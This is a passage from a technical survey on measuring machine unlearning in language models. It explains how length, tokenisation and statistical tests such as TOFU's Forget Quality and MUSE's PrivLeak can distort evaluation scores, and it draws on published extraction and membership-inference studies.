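| EM | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ES | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The model suppresses the fact equally in all three columns, but a reader who saw only the normalised probabilities would think it had forgotten the short answer and remembered the long one. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.001 for the fact in the 20-token answer, but about 0.18 in a five-token answer with the same filler.

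The arithmetic mean, Ren and colleagues' formula for "probability", is even less sensitive, because one token can lower it by at most 1/n. ES rises because all the text after the fact is easy to predict. If the fact came last, ES would be 0 at every length.

Longer answers have the opposite effect on Truth Ratio, pushing it towards 1, the value that suggests ignorance. If the answers differ only in the fact token, Truth Ratio is the n-th root of the wrong fact's probability divided by the correct one's, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. If the original model gives the correct fact a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.001, its Truth Ratio is 0.26 on a five-token answer and 0.71 on a 20-token answer. Longer answers can thus cause a false positive with normalised probability and a false negative with Truth Ratio.

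Perplexity grows with length unless the formula divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues write it as exp(−log p), where p is the probability of the whole answer, with no such division. Taken literally, their formula gives a perplexity of 13 for a 50-token passage in which each token has probability 0.95, while the usual per-token version gives 1.05.

ROUGE recall has the same weakness as EM, because one wrong word lowers the score less in a longer answer. Dorna and colleagues warn that this affects comparisons between benchmarks, since TOFU's answers are much longer than those to MUSE's knowledge questions.

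### Longer prefixes

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how prefix length affects extraction. They took sequences of 50 to 500 tokens from the Pile, gave GPT-Neo models everything except the last 50 tokens, and counted a sequence as extractable if greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly. For the model with six billion parameters, 33 per cent of the sequences were extractable with 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent with 450. The increase was roughly logarithmic, at about ten percentage points for each doubling of the prefix length. They call this the "discoverability phenomenon", meaning that some memorisation shows up only under favourable conditions such as a long prompt.

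These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented text repeated many times in the Pile, so they do not describe the Pile as a whole. In a random sample, the same model completed the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token sequences only 7 per cent of the time. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model trained on different data, did so 2 per cent of the time, so some of these endings were simply easy to predict.

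The main experiment also used a separate sample for each sequence length, matched for how often the text was repeated. But a 500-token string that recurs hundreds of times is more likely than a 100-token string to be a software licence or other boilerplate, so part of the increase may come from the kind of text.

The book study avoided this problem by varying the prefix within the same books. It used prefixes of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens and always scored the next 50 tokens. Longer prefixes again revealed more text, but not all of it. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, some sections between roughly the 75,000th and 120,000th characters could not be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B with any of these prefixes. Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on the book, completed only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. *The Landscape of Memorization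 in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that longer prefixes also increase extraction when attackers optimise part of the prompt instead of using plain text.

These controls show that a long prefix does not by itself make 50 tokens of unfamiliar prose extractable. They are weaker evidence about short facts, because a long enough extract from Tamboro's biography might mention the Douro and so let the model infer "Porto".

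A longer prefix can raise a score by giving the model more context and, if the passage has a fixed length, by leaving fewer tokens to predict. In the Tamboro example, the unlearned model gives the full sentence a probability of 0.25, but it gives the last token a probability of 0.30 given the first nine. The book study and Carlini and colleagues both score exactly 50 tokens, which isolates the effect of context.

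A model can also generate its own long prefix. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words of the first chapter, because each correct token became context for the next. Keeping prompts short is therefore a weak safeguard if the model is allowed to generate long outputs.

None of these models had undergone unlearning, and unlearned models may behave differently. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwarzschild and others in which a model unlearned with gradient ascent usually invented an answer to the full TOFU question but could still answer correctly when given only part of the question. Training against the full question may have taught the model to suppress the answer when it sees that exact wording. An evaluator who tested only longer prompts would miss this leak.

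Carlini and colleagues conclude from the prefix effect that a company could make extraction considerably harder by limiting the length of prompts. They also conclude that an auditor who wants to find what a model has memorised probably has to prompt it with the training data itself, since no known technique finds the hardest cases without a long context.

### How much text has to match

A shorter match span produces more positives, both true and false. Fifty tokens in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues averaged 127 characters, or about 25 words, which is longer than a typical sentence. *Memorization* (2025), another study of books, supplied 500 tokens and compared only the next 30 with the original, using a similarity score instead of an exact match. The longer prefix, shorter span and looser criterion all tend to increase the amount of memorisation detected, so the results are not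 directly comparable.

A probability threshold is valid only for the passage length at which it was tested. To reach a joint probability of 0.001, a 100-token passage needs a geometric mean of 0.93 per token, a 50-token passage needs 0.87, and a ten-token answer needs only 0.50. The retrained reference model was not trained on the ten-token Tamboro sentence, yet it gives the sentence a joint probability of 0.008, eight times the threshold from the book study.

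Evaluators must also decide which text an output may match. Carlini and colleagues normally counted an output only if it was the true continuation of its prompt. When they accepted any output that occurred somewhere in the training data along with its prompt, the match rate for text repeated 100 times rose from 15.8 to 32.6 per cent. An unlearned model could answer a prompt from one forget-set passage with text from another, and an evaluator who checked only for the expected continuation would count that as forgetting.

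For whole books, extraction coverage depends on the match span. The book study tested a 100-token window about every ten characters and counted a character as covered if an extractable 50-token ending included it. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter novel, coverage was 91 per cent when an ending needed a probability of at least 1 per cent to count as extractable, 75 per cent at a threshold of 10 per cent, and 43 per cent at 50 per cent. Longer endings would have lower joint probabilities, so fewer would pass the same threshold, but each one that passed would cover more characters.

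At the other extreme, an evaluator can search the output for the single word "Porto". This catches "He comes from Porto", which ROUGE-L misses, but it also flags a model that answers by listing ten Portuguese cities. Accidental matches become more common as the allowed output length increases.

### How much the model may write

Adding text to the end of an output can raise ROUGE-L recall but never lower it, because the existing match remains. F1 falls whenever the share of new words that extend the match is less than half the current F1.

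Suppose a model answers the question about Tamboro's birthplace with three sentences:

1. Nils Tamboro was born in Porto.
2. He later moved to Paris and wrote several novels about the sea.
3. He left the city of his birth at the age of nineteen.

A second model writes the same text with "Lisbon" in place of "Porto". The reference answer is still "Nils Tamboro was born in the city of Porto".

| Text scored | Words | Porto: recall | Porto: F1 | Lisbon: recall | Lisbon: F1 |
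|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| All three sentences | 30 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

The third sentence raises recall because it contains "the city of", even though it doesn't identify the city. From the second sentence on, ROUGE-L cannot distinguish the correct birthplace from the wrong one. Ren and colleagues explain that evaluators usually prefer recall because answers often contain extra material that should not affect the score. That works when the extra words don't occur in the reference, but a long answer is likely to repeat some of the reference's common words.

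A cap on new tokens reverses these changes. Stopping the first model after one sentence lowers recall from 0.89 to 0.67 and raises F1 from 0.41 to 0.80. If the model had written two sentences about Tamboro's novels before naming Porto, the same cap would have removed the birthplace, and the evaluator would have recorded a false negative.

The cap on output length also limits the best possible score on a long passage. If the reference continuation has 256 words and the cap stops the model after 128 correct words, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. Cutting the reference to 128 words removes this limit.

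In Dorna and colleagues' example settings for MUSE's verbatim score, the OpenUnlearning software lets the model generate at most 128 new tokens and scores them by ROUGE-L F1. It loads the MUSE news texts with a maximum length of 2,048 tokens. TOFU's original code pads every sequence to 512 tokens, while OpenUnlearning pads only to the longest sequence in each batch. This saves memory and computing time, and it should not affect scores as long as the program ignores the padding. The lengths of 512 and 2,048 tokens apply to the text that goes into the model, not to the answers it generates.

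### Answers that follow a long reasoning passage

Large reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer and place a marker between the two. A cap of 128 tokens may be enough for a MUSE passage, but it can easily stop such a model mid-reasoning. The final answer is then empty, so exact match and ROUGE-L are 0, whatever the model would have written next.

Some unlearning methods produce the same empty answer even without a cap. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested several methods, including R²MU, on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with written-out reasoning. R²MU pushes the model's internal representation of its reasoning about the forget set towards random vectors. The reasoning of R²MU models collapsed on 95 to 100 per cent of forget-set prompts. In the paper's example, the model writes a few disconnected words, then repeats itself and never reaches the marker that ends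 the reasoning.

Raising the cap helps separate the two causes, because a working model eventually finishes while a looping one continues until it reaches the cap. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores collapse explicitly with the Natural Forgetting Response Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is automatically 0 if the output lacks the closing marker, has an abnormal length, repeats itself heavily or is gibberish. A language model judges only the outputs that pass these checks. The score measures reply quality and complements a leakage score. It still requires a generous cap, because a healthy model that runs out of tokens also fails to write the closing marker.

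Scoring only the final answer can also miss disclosures, since *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a model's reasoning can reveal the target even when its final answer doesn't. The paper grades reasoning passages by how much they disclose and accepts only those with no information related to the target. Maccoby and Wang give an example in which someone asks what inspired the fictitious author Kalkidan Abera to write about health. The unlearned model's reasoning mentions that she is Ethiopian and names one of her books, neither of which was in the question.

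*CiPO* (2026) uses one judge prompt to mark the final answer right or wrong and another to rate leakage in the reasoning from 0 to 1. The leakage rating is likely to rise with the length of the reasoning, because a longer passage has more places where something could leak. If each sentence independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent in ten sentences and 63 per cent in 100.

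A method can lower such a rating by shortening the reasoning without removing the model's knowledge. Maccoby and Wang's REDaCT cuts the reasoning at the first sentence that a detector flags and steers the model towards a refusal. In their example, one harmless sentence of reasoning remains. They acknowledge that this does not delete the knowledge, since the weights stay the same.

Token-level scores have a similar problem when an average covers both parts of the output. Suppose the reasoning has 500 tokens with an average loss of 0.1, and the final answer has 20 tokens with an average loss of 2. The average over all 520 tokens is 0.17, which hides the change in the answer. During training, Yan and colleagues average each part separately and weight the two averages equally, which here would give 1.05. For evaluation, reporting both averages is more informative, because a leak may occur in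 either part.

### What to report

A published score should come with all four lengths and a note on whether the evaluator cut the reference to fit the output cap. The share of outputs that reached the cap is also useful because, if it is high, many of the zeros may come from unfinished answers.

The evaluator should also report the probability of the fact-bearing tokens alone, given the correct text before them. These tokens have to be marked by hand or with an automatic method, such as the core-token selection in the DCUE metric. If a fact takes several tokens, as a birth date might, their joint probability shows how likely the model is to produce the whole fact. Averaging their probabilities would again obscure a hard-to-predict token among easy ones.

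A curve over several lengths is more informative than a score at one length. With a single score at 128 tokens, a model that never names Porto looks the same as one that names it at token 150. Much of this information takes no extra computation to get. A single teacher-forced pass gives each token's probability, and multiplying these in order gives the joint probability of the first 10, 20 or 50 tokens. To vary the output cap, the evaluator can generate each answer once with a generous limit, cut the saved text at 32, 64, 128 and 512 tokens, and score each version. Only varying the prefix length generally requires new generations.

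## How tokenisation changes the score

Model families use different tokenisers, so a name that takes two tokens in one model may take five in another. Because most token-level metrics divide by the number of tokens, their scores can differ between two models that are equally likely to produce the name. No published study appears to have isolated this effect in unlearning metrics. The evidence comes from arithmetic on the formulas and from measurements on language models that had not undergone unlearning.

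### How a tokeniser splits text

*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes byte-pair encoding (BPE), the basis of most modern tokenisers. Before training a model, its developers run a program over a large collection of text. The program starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokeniser cuts it into characters, then repeatedly applies the highest-priority merge that fits until none does.

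Suppose the rules, in order, are o + r → or, P + or → Por, t + o → to, and Por + to → Porto. The tokeniser turns P, o, r, t, o into the single token "Porto". A tokeniser that lacks the last rule stops at "Por" and "to". One built mostly from Chinese text might lack all four rules and leave the five letters separate. Common words usually become single tokens, while rare names stay in pieces. The number of pieces depends on the text and vocabulary size the developers chose.

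A single model's tokeniser can also split the same name in different ways. Tokens often include the space before a word, so "Tamboro" may have different tokens at the start of a line than in the middle of a sentence. This could affect an answer that repeats a name from the question. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, measured the loss on repeated words in news articles. For words of more than one token, the average loss was 12.2 at the first occurrence and 4.1 when the word recurred with the same split, but 20.4 when it recurred with a different one. Part of that increase may come from the second split being unusual, since the model had trained only on standard splits.

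### The same text with different scores

Suppose two models each give the name "Tamboro" a total probability of 0.1, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into five. Length normalisation then takes the square root of the total for the first model and the fifth root for the second:

| Score | Two tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.32 | 0.63 |
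| Loss per token | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity | 3.2 | 1.6 |

An evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 would report that the first model had stopped producing the name and the second had not, although a single sample from either model is equally likely to contain it. The second model can score higher even when it is less likely to produce the name. If its total probability were only 0.05, its normalised score would still be 0.55, compared with 0.32 for the first model.

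EM and ES also count in tokens. In the Tamboro example, the retrained reference model knows the sentence pattern but not the city. Suppose it misses only the first piece of "Porto" and, once given that piece, predicts the rest correctly:

| Split of "Porto" | Tokens in the answer | Joint probability | Length-normalised probability | EM | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | 10 | 0.008 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
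| Por, to | 11 | 0.008 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| P, o, r, t, o | 14 | 0.008 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

The model was never trained on the birthplace, but its ES rises from 0 to 0.29 because teacher forcing supplies the first letter and the model completes a familiar city name. The model might also miss the second letter, since Paris starts with P too, and ES would then be 0.21.

Truth Ratio compares answers that may have different numbers of tokens, so tokenisation can change the score even for a single model. Suppose a model gives the paraphrase "Nils Tamboro's birthplace is Porto" a probability of 0.6 for each of the first six tokens and 0.30 for Porto. The only wrong answer replaces Porto with a city whose total probability is 0.01. If that city is one token, Truth Ratio is 0.62. If it takes four tokens, Truth Ratio is 0.85, which looks much more like ignorance. An evaluator who picks wrong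 answers with rare names that split into many tokens therefore makes forgetting look more complete.

Extraction tests have the same problem because, as Cooper and colleagues note, they commonly fix the target at 50 tokens. Fifty tokens averaged 127 characters in Carlini and colleagues' study. With a tokeniser that averages four characters per token, the model would have to reproduce 200 characters to pass the same 50-token test.

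Tokenisation can affect how much a model memorises, as well as how the score is calculated. *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* (2021) reports that models with larger vocabularies were better at recovering answers from their training data, even when the number of parameters was fixed. If two models with different tokenisers have different scores, part of the difference may therefore be due to memorisation.

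### Where the prompt ends

Evaluators often split a text into a prompt and a continuation and tokenise each part separately. This can produce a token sequence that rarely or never occurred in training. *SuperBPE* (2025) gives a minimal example in which the vocabulary contains the tokens A, B and AB. The tokeniser always encodes the text "AB" as the single token AB, so the token B never follows the token A during training. The model therefore learns not to predict B after a prompt that ends in A, even if "AB" is the most common string in the language.

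A single space at the end of a prompt can change the score. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", which begins the proverb that ends "one-eyed man is king". The model gave the token " one", which includes the space, a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the proverb had to continue with the token "one", without a space, which had a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Greedy decoding instead produced "ills of the world". An evaluator who left that space in the prompt would conclude that the model did not know the proverb.

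Cutting a prompt inside a word causes similar errors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, ended a prompt for Llama 3.2 1B with "natural language processin". The model gave the missing "g" a probability of only 0.002, because the tokeniser normally encodes "processing" as one token. Cutting the reference answer inside a word can also lower its probability. After "natural language", the model gave "processing" a probability of 0.788 but "processin" only 0.0000135. An evaluator who cuts every reference answer after, say, 100 characters will sometimes split a word and record a false negative.

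Tokens rarely cross the boundary between prompt and answer when an English prompt ends in a complete word with no space after it, because tokenisers usually split text at spaces before applying the merge rules. Chat formats also prevent crossing by placing a marker between the question and the answer. Crossing is more likely in passage continuation and in plain-text templates that end in "Answer: " with a trailing space.

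Ending a prompt at a complete word gives less protection in other languages and in code. Xu and colleagues found that 14 to 25 per cent of word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. German compounds can cause the same problem: one tokeniser splits "Eigelb" (egg yolk) into "E", "igel" and "b", although the word consists of "Ei" and "gelb". Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, ending either at a token boundary or at a word boundary inside a token. The prompt contained the whole sentence, so the models did not have to guess the continuation. When the supplied text ended inside a token, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 94 to 15 per cent in Chinese, from 89 to 16 per cent in German and from 88 to 5 per cent in code.

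Larger models did no better and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser usually splits text, so they assign less probability to splits that were absent from training. If this is right, the models that have memorised a passage best may also be the most likely to fail when the prompt is badly cut.

### One string, many token sequences

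The tokeniser always produces the same standard split for a given text, but the model can write that text in other ways. With the vocabulary a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, the word "cab" has four possible splits: cab, ca + b, c + ab, and c + a + b. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, use this example to show that the probability of a string S is a sum over all its token sequences T:

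P(S) = Σ P(T), over every T that spells S

The usual score counts only the standard way of splitting the string into tokens. The full probability that the model writes the string is the sum over all possible splits. No term in that sum can be negative, so the usual score is a lower bound on the full probability. A high score therefore proves that the model can produce the text, but a model with a low score may still be able to produce it through other splits.

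Computing the sum exactly is impractical for long texts. The word "Tokens" alone has 52 splits in Llama 2's vocabulary, and Geh and colleagues prove that the general problem is #P-hard, a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw K splits T₁ … T_K from a distribution Q that covers every valid split of the string and compute

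P(S) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ P(Tₖ) / Q(Tₖ)

Dividing by Q corrects for the fact that the sampling procedure draws some splits more often than others.

The measured gaps are mostly small. Cao and Rimell trained models on English and German news and used 128 splits per document. Including the extra splits lowered perplexity by at most 0.6 per cent on news, but by up to 1.9 per cent on scientific abstracts and 0.9 per cent on German web text. Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, and usually found a gap in log-likelihood of less than 0.5 per cent, though it reached 1.3 per cent for Basque and 2.0 per cent for transcribed speeches.

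These percentages refer to logarithms, so even small ones can mean large differences in probability. For GPT-2, the gap was 0.005 bits per character on Wikipedia and 0.020 on the speeches. Over 127 characters, the Wikipedia gap implies a total probability about 1.6 times that of the standard split, and the speech gap implies one about six times as high. The factor has to be smaller for well-memorised text, because if the standard split already has a probability of 0.5, adding the other splits can at most double it. The correction therefore matters most when the score is low, which is when an evaluator is likely to report that the content is gone.

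Names deserve particular attention. In GPT-2's Wikipedia text, the standard split had a probability above 0.999 under the sampling procedure for 90 per cent of words. The probability was below 0.5 for 0.7 per cent of words, including "Pugong" and "temnospondyls". Geh and colleagues found an extreme case, the made-up word "Hypnopaturist". Its standard split, Hyp + nop + atu + rist, accounted for only 0.04 per cent of the word's probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist accounted for 99.5 per cent, so the standard score would be too low by a factor of 2,500. On ordinary sentences, however, their estimates of the full sum were never meaningfully higher than the standard score.

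Vieira and colleagues report a much larger gap. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.76 bits per byte with the standard split and about 0.64 when they summed over likely splits, a difference of 16 per cent. They used only the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, probably less than two pages, so their result is weaker evidence about typical text than the broader samples in the other studies.

It is unknown whether unlearning widens the gap. Fine-tuning on the forget set teaches the original model the standard split of each name, so the gap should be small at first. Gradient ascent then lowers the probability of that split. Some of the freed probability could go to other splits of the same name, which decode to the same text. This would be a version of the squeezing effect in which even the wording stays the same, and a teacher-forced score on the standard split would not detect it.

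Unusual token splits in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour, though models often handle them. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models could internally recover words from input split into single characters or at random points.

### How ROUGE splits words

ROUGE-L works on finished text and splits it into words by its own rule, so the model's tokeniser does not directly affect the score. The tokeniser can still affect it indirectly if there is a cap on new tokens, because a model with longer tokens can write more before it reaches the cap. ROUGE-L's splitting rule causes other errors.

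Google Research's ROUGE code replaces every non-alphanumeric character with a space by default. A programmer's online note, *rouge score*, quotes this rule from the source code and adds that it removes Japanese text. Hugging Face's metric libraries use this code and its default splitter, according to a reply in the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*. The documentation for TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, which imitates Google's package, describes the same default.

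Japanese characters are letters by most definitions, so their removal suggests that the rule keeps only digits and the unaccented letters a to z. Accented letters would then also become spaces, and the city name "Guimarães" would split into "guimar" and "es". If the reference answer is "born in Guimarães" and the model writes "born in Guimaraes", without the accent, only two of the reference's four words match, so ROUGE recall is 0.5 even though the model named the right city.

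The default rule drops Japanese and Chinese characters, so a text written entirely in them has nothing left to compare, and even a perfect copy of the reference scores zero. Mixed text can instead score too high. Hwang and colleagues kept the names of their invented people in Latin letters in every language, so under the default rule a Chinese answer with the right name and the wrong religion would be reduced to the name and get a full score. But their Llama 2 model's ROUGE-L in Chinese equalled its exact-match score, so they probably used a splitter that treats a Chinese answer more or less as one word. ROUGE-L scores that two papers report for the same Chinese answers can therefore measure quite different things.

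Evaluators can replace the default word splitter. TorchMetrics accepts a custom function to split words, and LangCheck, another evaluation library, connects Japanese word splitters to Google's package. But scores from different splitters are not comparable, so evaluators should name the splitter they used when they publish a score.

### Remedies and their costs

Normalising by characters or bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same denominator. "Tamboro" has seven letters, so a total probability of 0.1 becomes 0.72 per character under either split. Chirkova and colleagues normalise by characters, and Cao and Rimell by words separated by spaces. However, per-character scores cluster closer to 1. For the full Tamboro sentence, the original model scores 0.99 per character and the retrained reference model 0.89, compared with 0.97 and 0.62 per token. Normalising by bytes also makes languages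 harder to compare, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one. When every model is scored on the same text, the total probability is easier to interpret and needs no normalisation.

To avoid the boundary problem in English, the evaluator can cut texts between words and keep each space with the word that follows. In any language, the evaluator can tokenise the whole text first and cut the token sequence, though some cuts will fall inside words. Neither option helps when a user or a test set fixes the prompt as plain text. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model write it again, requiring the new text to match what was removed. For Qwen3-32B, this raised accuracy in the repetition task to 99 per cent in Chinese, 83 per cent in German and 94 per cent in code. It fails when the boundary problem extends back more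 than one token. ByteSampler, which considers every token sequence consistent with the prompt, reached 100 per cent in all three and needed only about one extra run of the model per prompt. Both methods require control over decoding, which an outside auditor with only a chat window doesn't have.

Vieira and colleagues' method converts the model's token probabilities into character probabilities, which deals with both the boundary problem and alternative splits. It keeps only the most promising token sequences at each step. With eight groups of these sequences, it processed about 65 bytes per second for Llama 3.2 1B and 27 for Llama 3.1 8B. At those speeds, scoring 400 answers of 200 bytes each would take about 20 minutes for the smaller model and 50 for the larger, while ordinary teacher forcing needs one pass per answer. Importance sampling is also slow, because each sample requires working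 through the text block by block. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) investigates estimates that need less computation.

Instead of comparing tokens, the evaluator can sample answers, convert them to text and search for the string "Porto". This finds the name however the model split it into tokens, but it takes many samples to detect a rare leak, and it still misses a translation or a different spelling.

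The easiest remedy is to compare scores only between models with the same tokeniser. The original, unlearned and retrained reference models normally share one, so a fall in ES on the same answers cannot come from a change in how the text is split into tokens. Comparisons between model families are less reliable. Wang and colleagues found a higher ES for Llama-2-7B than for Phi-1.5 before unlearning, but the two models have different tokenisers, so the gap alone does not show that Llama had memorised more of the text.

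## Comparing the score with a model that never saw the data

A model that never saw the targeted content can still score above zero, so zero is usually the wrong target for unlearning. For MUSE, Lee and colleagues trained a reference model without the Harry Potter novels, and it still scored 14.3 out of 100 for continuing passages from them and 28.9 for answering questions about them. Knowledge from the retain set, lucky guesses and stock phrasing probably account for most of these scores. The unlearning methods gradient ascent and NPO each reduced both scores to 0.0, well below the reference model's.

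A reference model can give quite specific answers about data it never saw. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, asked a reference model what the father of the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa does for a living. The TOFU answer is civil engineer. The reference model's most likely answers were a professional videographer (probability about 0.30) and a respected dermatologist in Taipei (about 0.15).

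Over-unlearning, which means pushing a score beyond the reference model's, can reveal what a developer removed. If a model answers questions about every author except one, and writes nonsense about that one, an observer can infer that someone had that author removed. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, the term for an attempt to hide something that draws attention to it. This matters for a patient whose presence in the training data is itself sensitive, but much less for hazardous knowledge, where a developer may be happy to announce what it removed.

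### Forget Quality step by step

Maini and colleagues built the comparison with a reference model into TOFU as a score called Forget Quality.

1. The evaluator computes the Truth Ratio, which sets the probability of wrong answers against that of a correct paraphrase, for every question in the forget set. They do this once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference model.
2. For each model and every value x, they find the share of questions with a Truth Ratio of x or less. This gives two rising curves, F_U(x) for the unlearned model and F_R(x) for the reference model.
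3. They take the largest vertical gap between the curves, D = max |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.
4. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of Truth Ratios came from the same distribution.
5. They report p as the Forget Quality. A value below 0.05 means that the test can tell the models apart, and evaluators read a high value as successful forgetting.

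Maini and colleagues chose the KS test because alternatives such as the t-test compare only averages or medians. The KS test works well in clear cases. For Llama-2-7B and the forget set of 20 authors, comparing the original model with the reference model gave a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Comparing reference models trained on 90, 95 and 99 per cent of the data with one another on forget-set questions gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99.

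### When a high p-value means too little data

With n questions per model, the test rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions at significance level α if

D > √( −ln(α/2) / 2 ) · √(2/n)

At the 5 per cent level the first factor is 1.36. TOFU's three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions, so the gap has to exceed 0.30, 0.14 or 0.10 respectively. The same gap can therefore pass on one forget set and fail badly on another:

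| Largest gap D | p with 40 questions | p with 200 questions | p with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0007 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.30 | 0.055 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a Forget Quality of 0.99 on the smallest forget set and notes that this is close to the upper bound of 1. Forget Quality is a p-value, and with the 40 questions in that set, 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 0.10. The same gap would fail on the largest set.

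*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports p-values of 0.77 on the smallest set and 0.0014 on the middle one for its method, GUARD-IT. These differ by a factor of 550, but the measured gaps between GUARD-IT and the reference model are about 0.15 and 0.19. GUARD-IT imitated the reference model almost as well on the middle set, but that set has more questions, which made the difference easier to detect.

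A significance test is designed to avoid reporting a difference that isn't there, so its default result is "no difference found". Forget Quality counts that default result as a pass. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats p ≥ 0.05 as good forgetting and justifies the threshold by citing a dataset size of 4,000 instances. That is the size of the full TOFU dataset, but the test's sensitivity depends only on the forget set.

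Reporting D with a margin of error would be more honest. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a conservative margin. At 95 per cent confidence, an observed gap of 0.10 is compatible with a true gap of up to 0.57 with 40 questions and up to 0.25 with 400. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but the 40 questions concern only two authors. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds images to the data on fictitious authors, compared the p-value with standard measures of distance between distributions. The p-value sometimes failed to reflect differences in the data, so the paper used one of those measures, the Jensen–Shannon distance, instead.

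### What else Forget Quality misses

The wording of the correct answer affects the result. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn two authors from Llama 3.1 8B and reported the logarithm of p, where 0 is best. It rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards, yet the model still stated word for word that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, so a rise in p isn't reliable evidence of progress. With the original answer in place of the paraphrase, the score fell to −31.05. The paper describes these as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions per model p can't fall below about 2 × 10⁻²³, so the scale is uncertain. On either a natural or a base-10 scale, −5.03 still fails at the 5 per cent level.

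The KS test also does not account for which question produced which Truth Ratio. The two curves can coincide even if the unlearned model retains the answer to question 1 and the reference model favors the correct answer to question 2 by chance.

Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes gibberish can get a high Forget Quality, so they report it alongside Model Utility. Model Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which are probability, ROUGE and Truth Ratio, each measured on the retain set, real authors and world facts. One very low score therefore pulls it down. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.80 and a harmonic mean of 0.08.

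Passing the test also does not show that the content has been removed from the weights. GUARD-IT can pass without changing the weights, by rotating the model's internal activations whenever a question resembles the forget set. Turani and colleagues say the content stays in the parameters. When they used the same trigger to add an instruction to refuse instead of rotating the activations, Forget Quality was only 0.003 on the smallest forget set, because the instruction hardly changed the probability of the correct answers.

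### Membership inference and PrivLeak

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most attacks on language models start from the text's token probabilities:

- The loss is the simplest score, since a low loss suggests a training text.
- Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the K per cent least probable tokens. Training texts tend to have fewer badly predicted tokens. With K at 10, the score for the ten-token Tamboro sentence is the log-probability of "Porto" alone, which is −0.08 for the original model, −1.20 for the unlearned model and −4.61 for the reference model.
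- The zlib score divides the total loss by the size of the text after compression with the zlib program. Repetitive text is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it, and the division corrects for that.

MUSE uses Min-K% Prob to compare the forget set with holdout texts, which come from the same source but were in neither model's training data. Lee and colleagues summarise the comparison by the AUC, the area under a curve of true against false detections. As they orient it, the AUC is the chance that a random forget-set text looks less like training data than a random holdout text. A value of 0.5 means that the two groups look alike. On the news articles, the AUC was close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the reference model. PrivLeak expresses the unlearned model's AUC relative to the reference model's:

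PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference model) / AUC of reference model

With a reference AUC of 0.47, PrivLeak can range from −100 to about +113 per cent. Negative values indicate under-unlearning, where forget-set texts still look familiar, and positive values indicate over-unlearning. Lee and colleagues accept anything within 5 per cent of zero. These are their results for the news articles, with all scores in per cent:

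| Model | Passage continuation | Questions on forget set | PrivLeak | Questions on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
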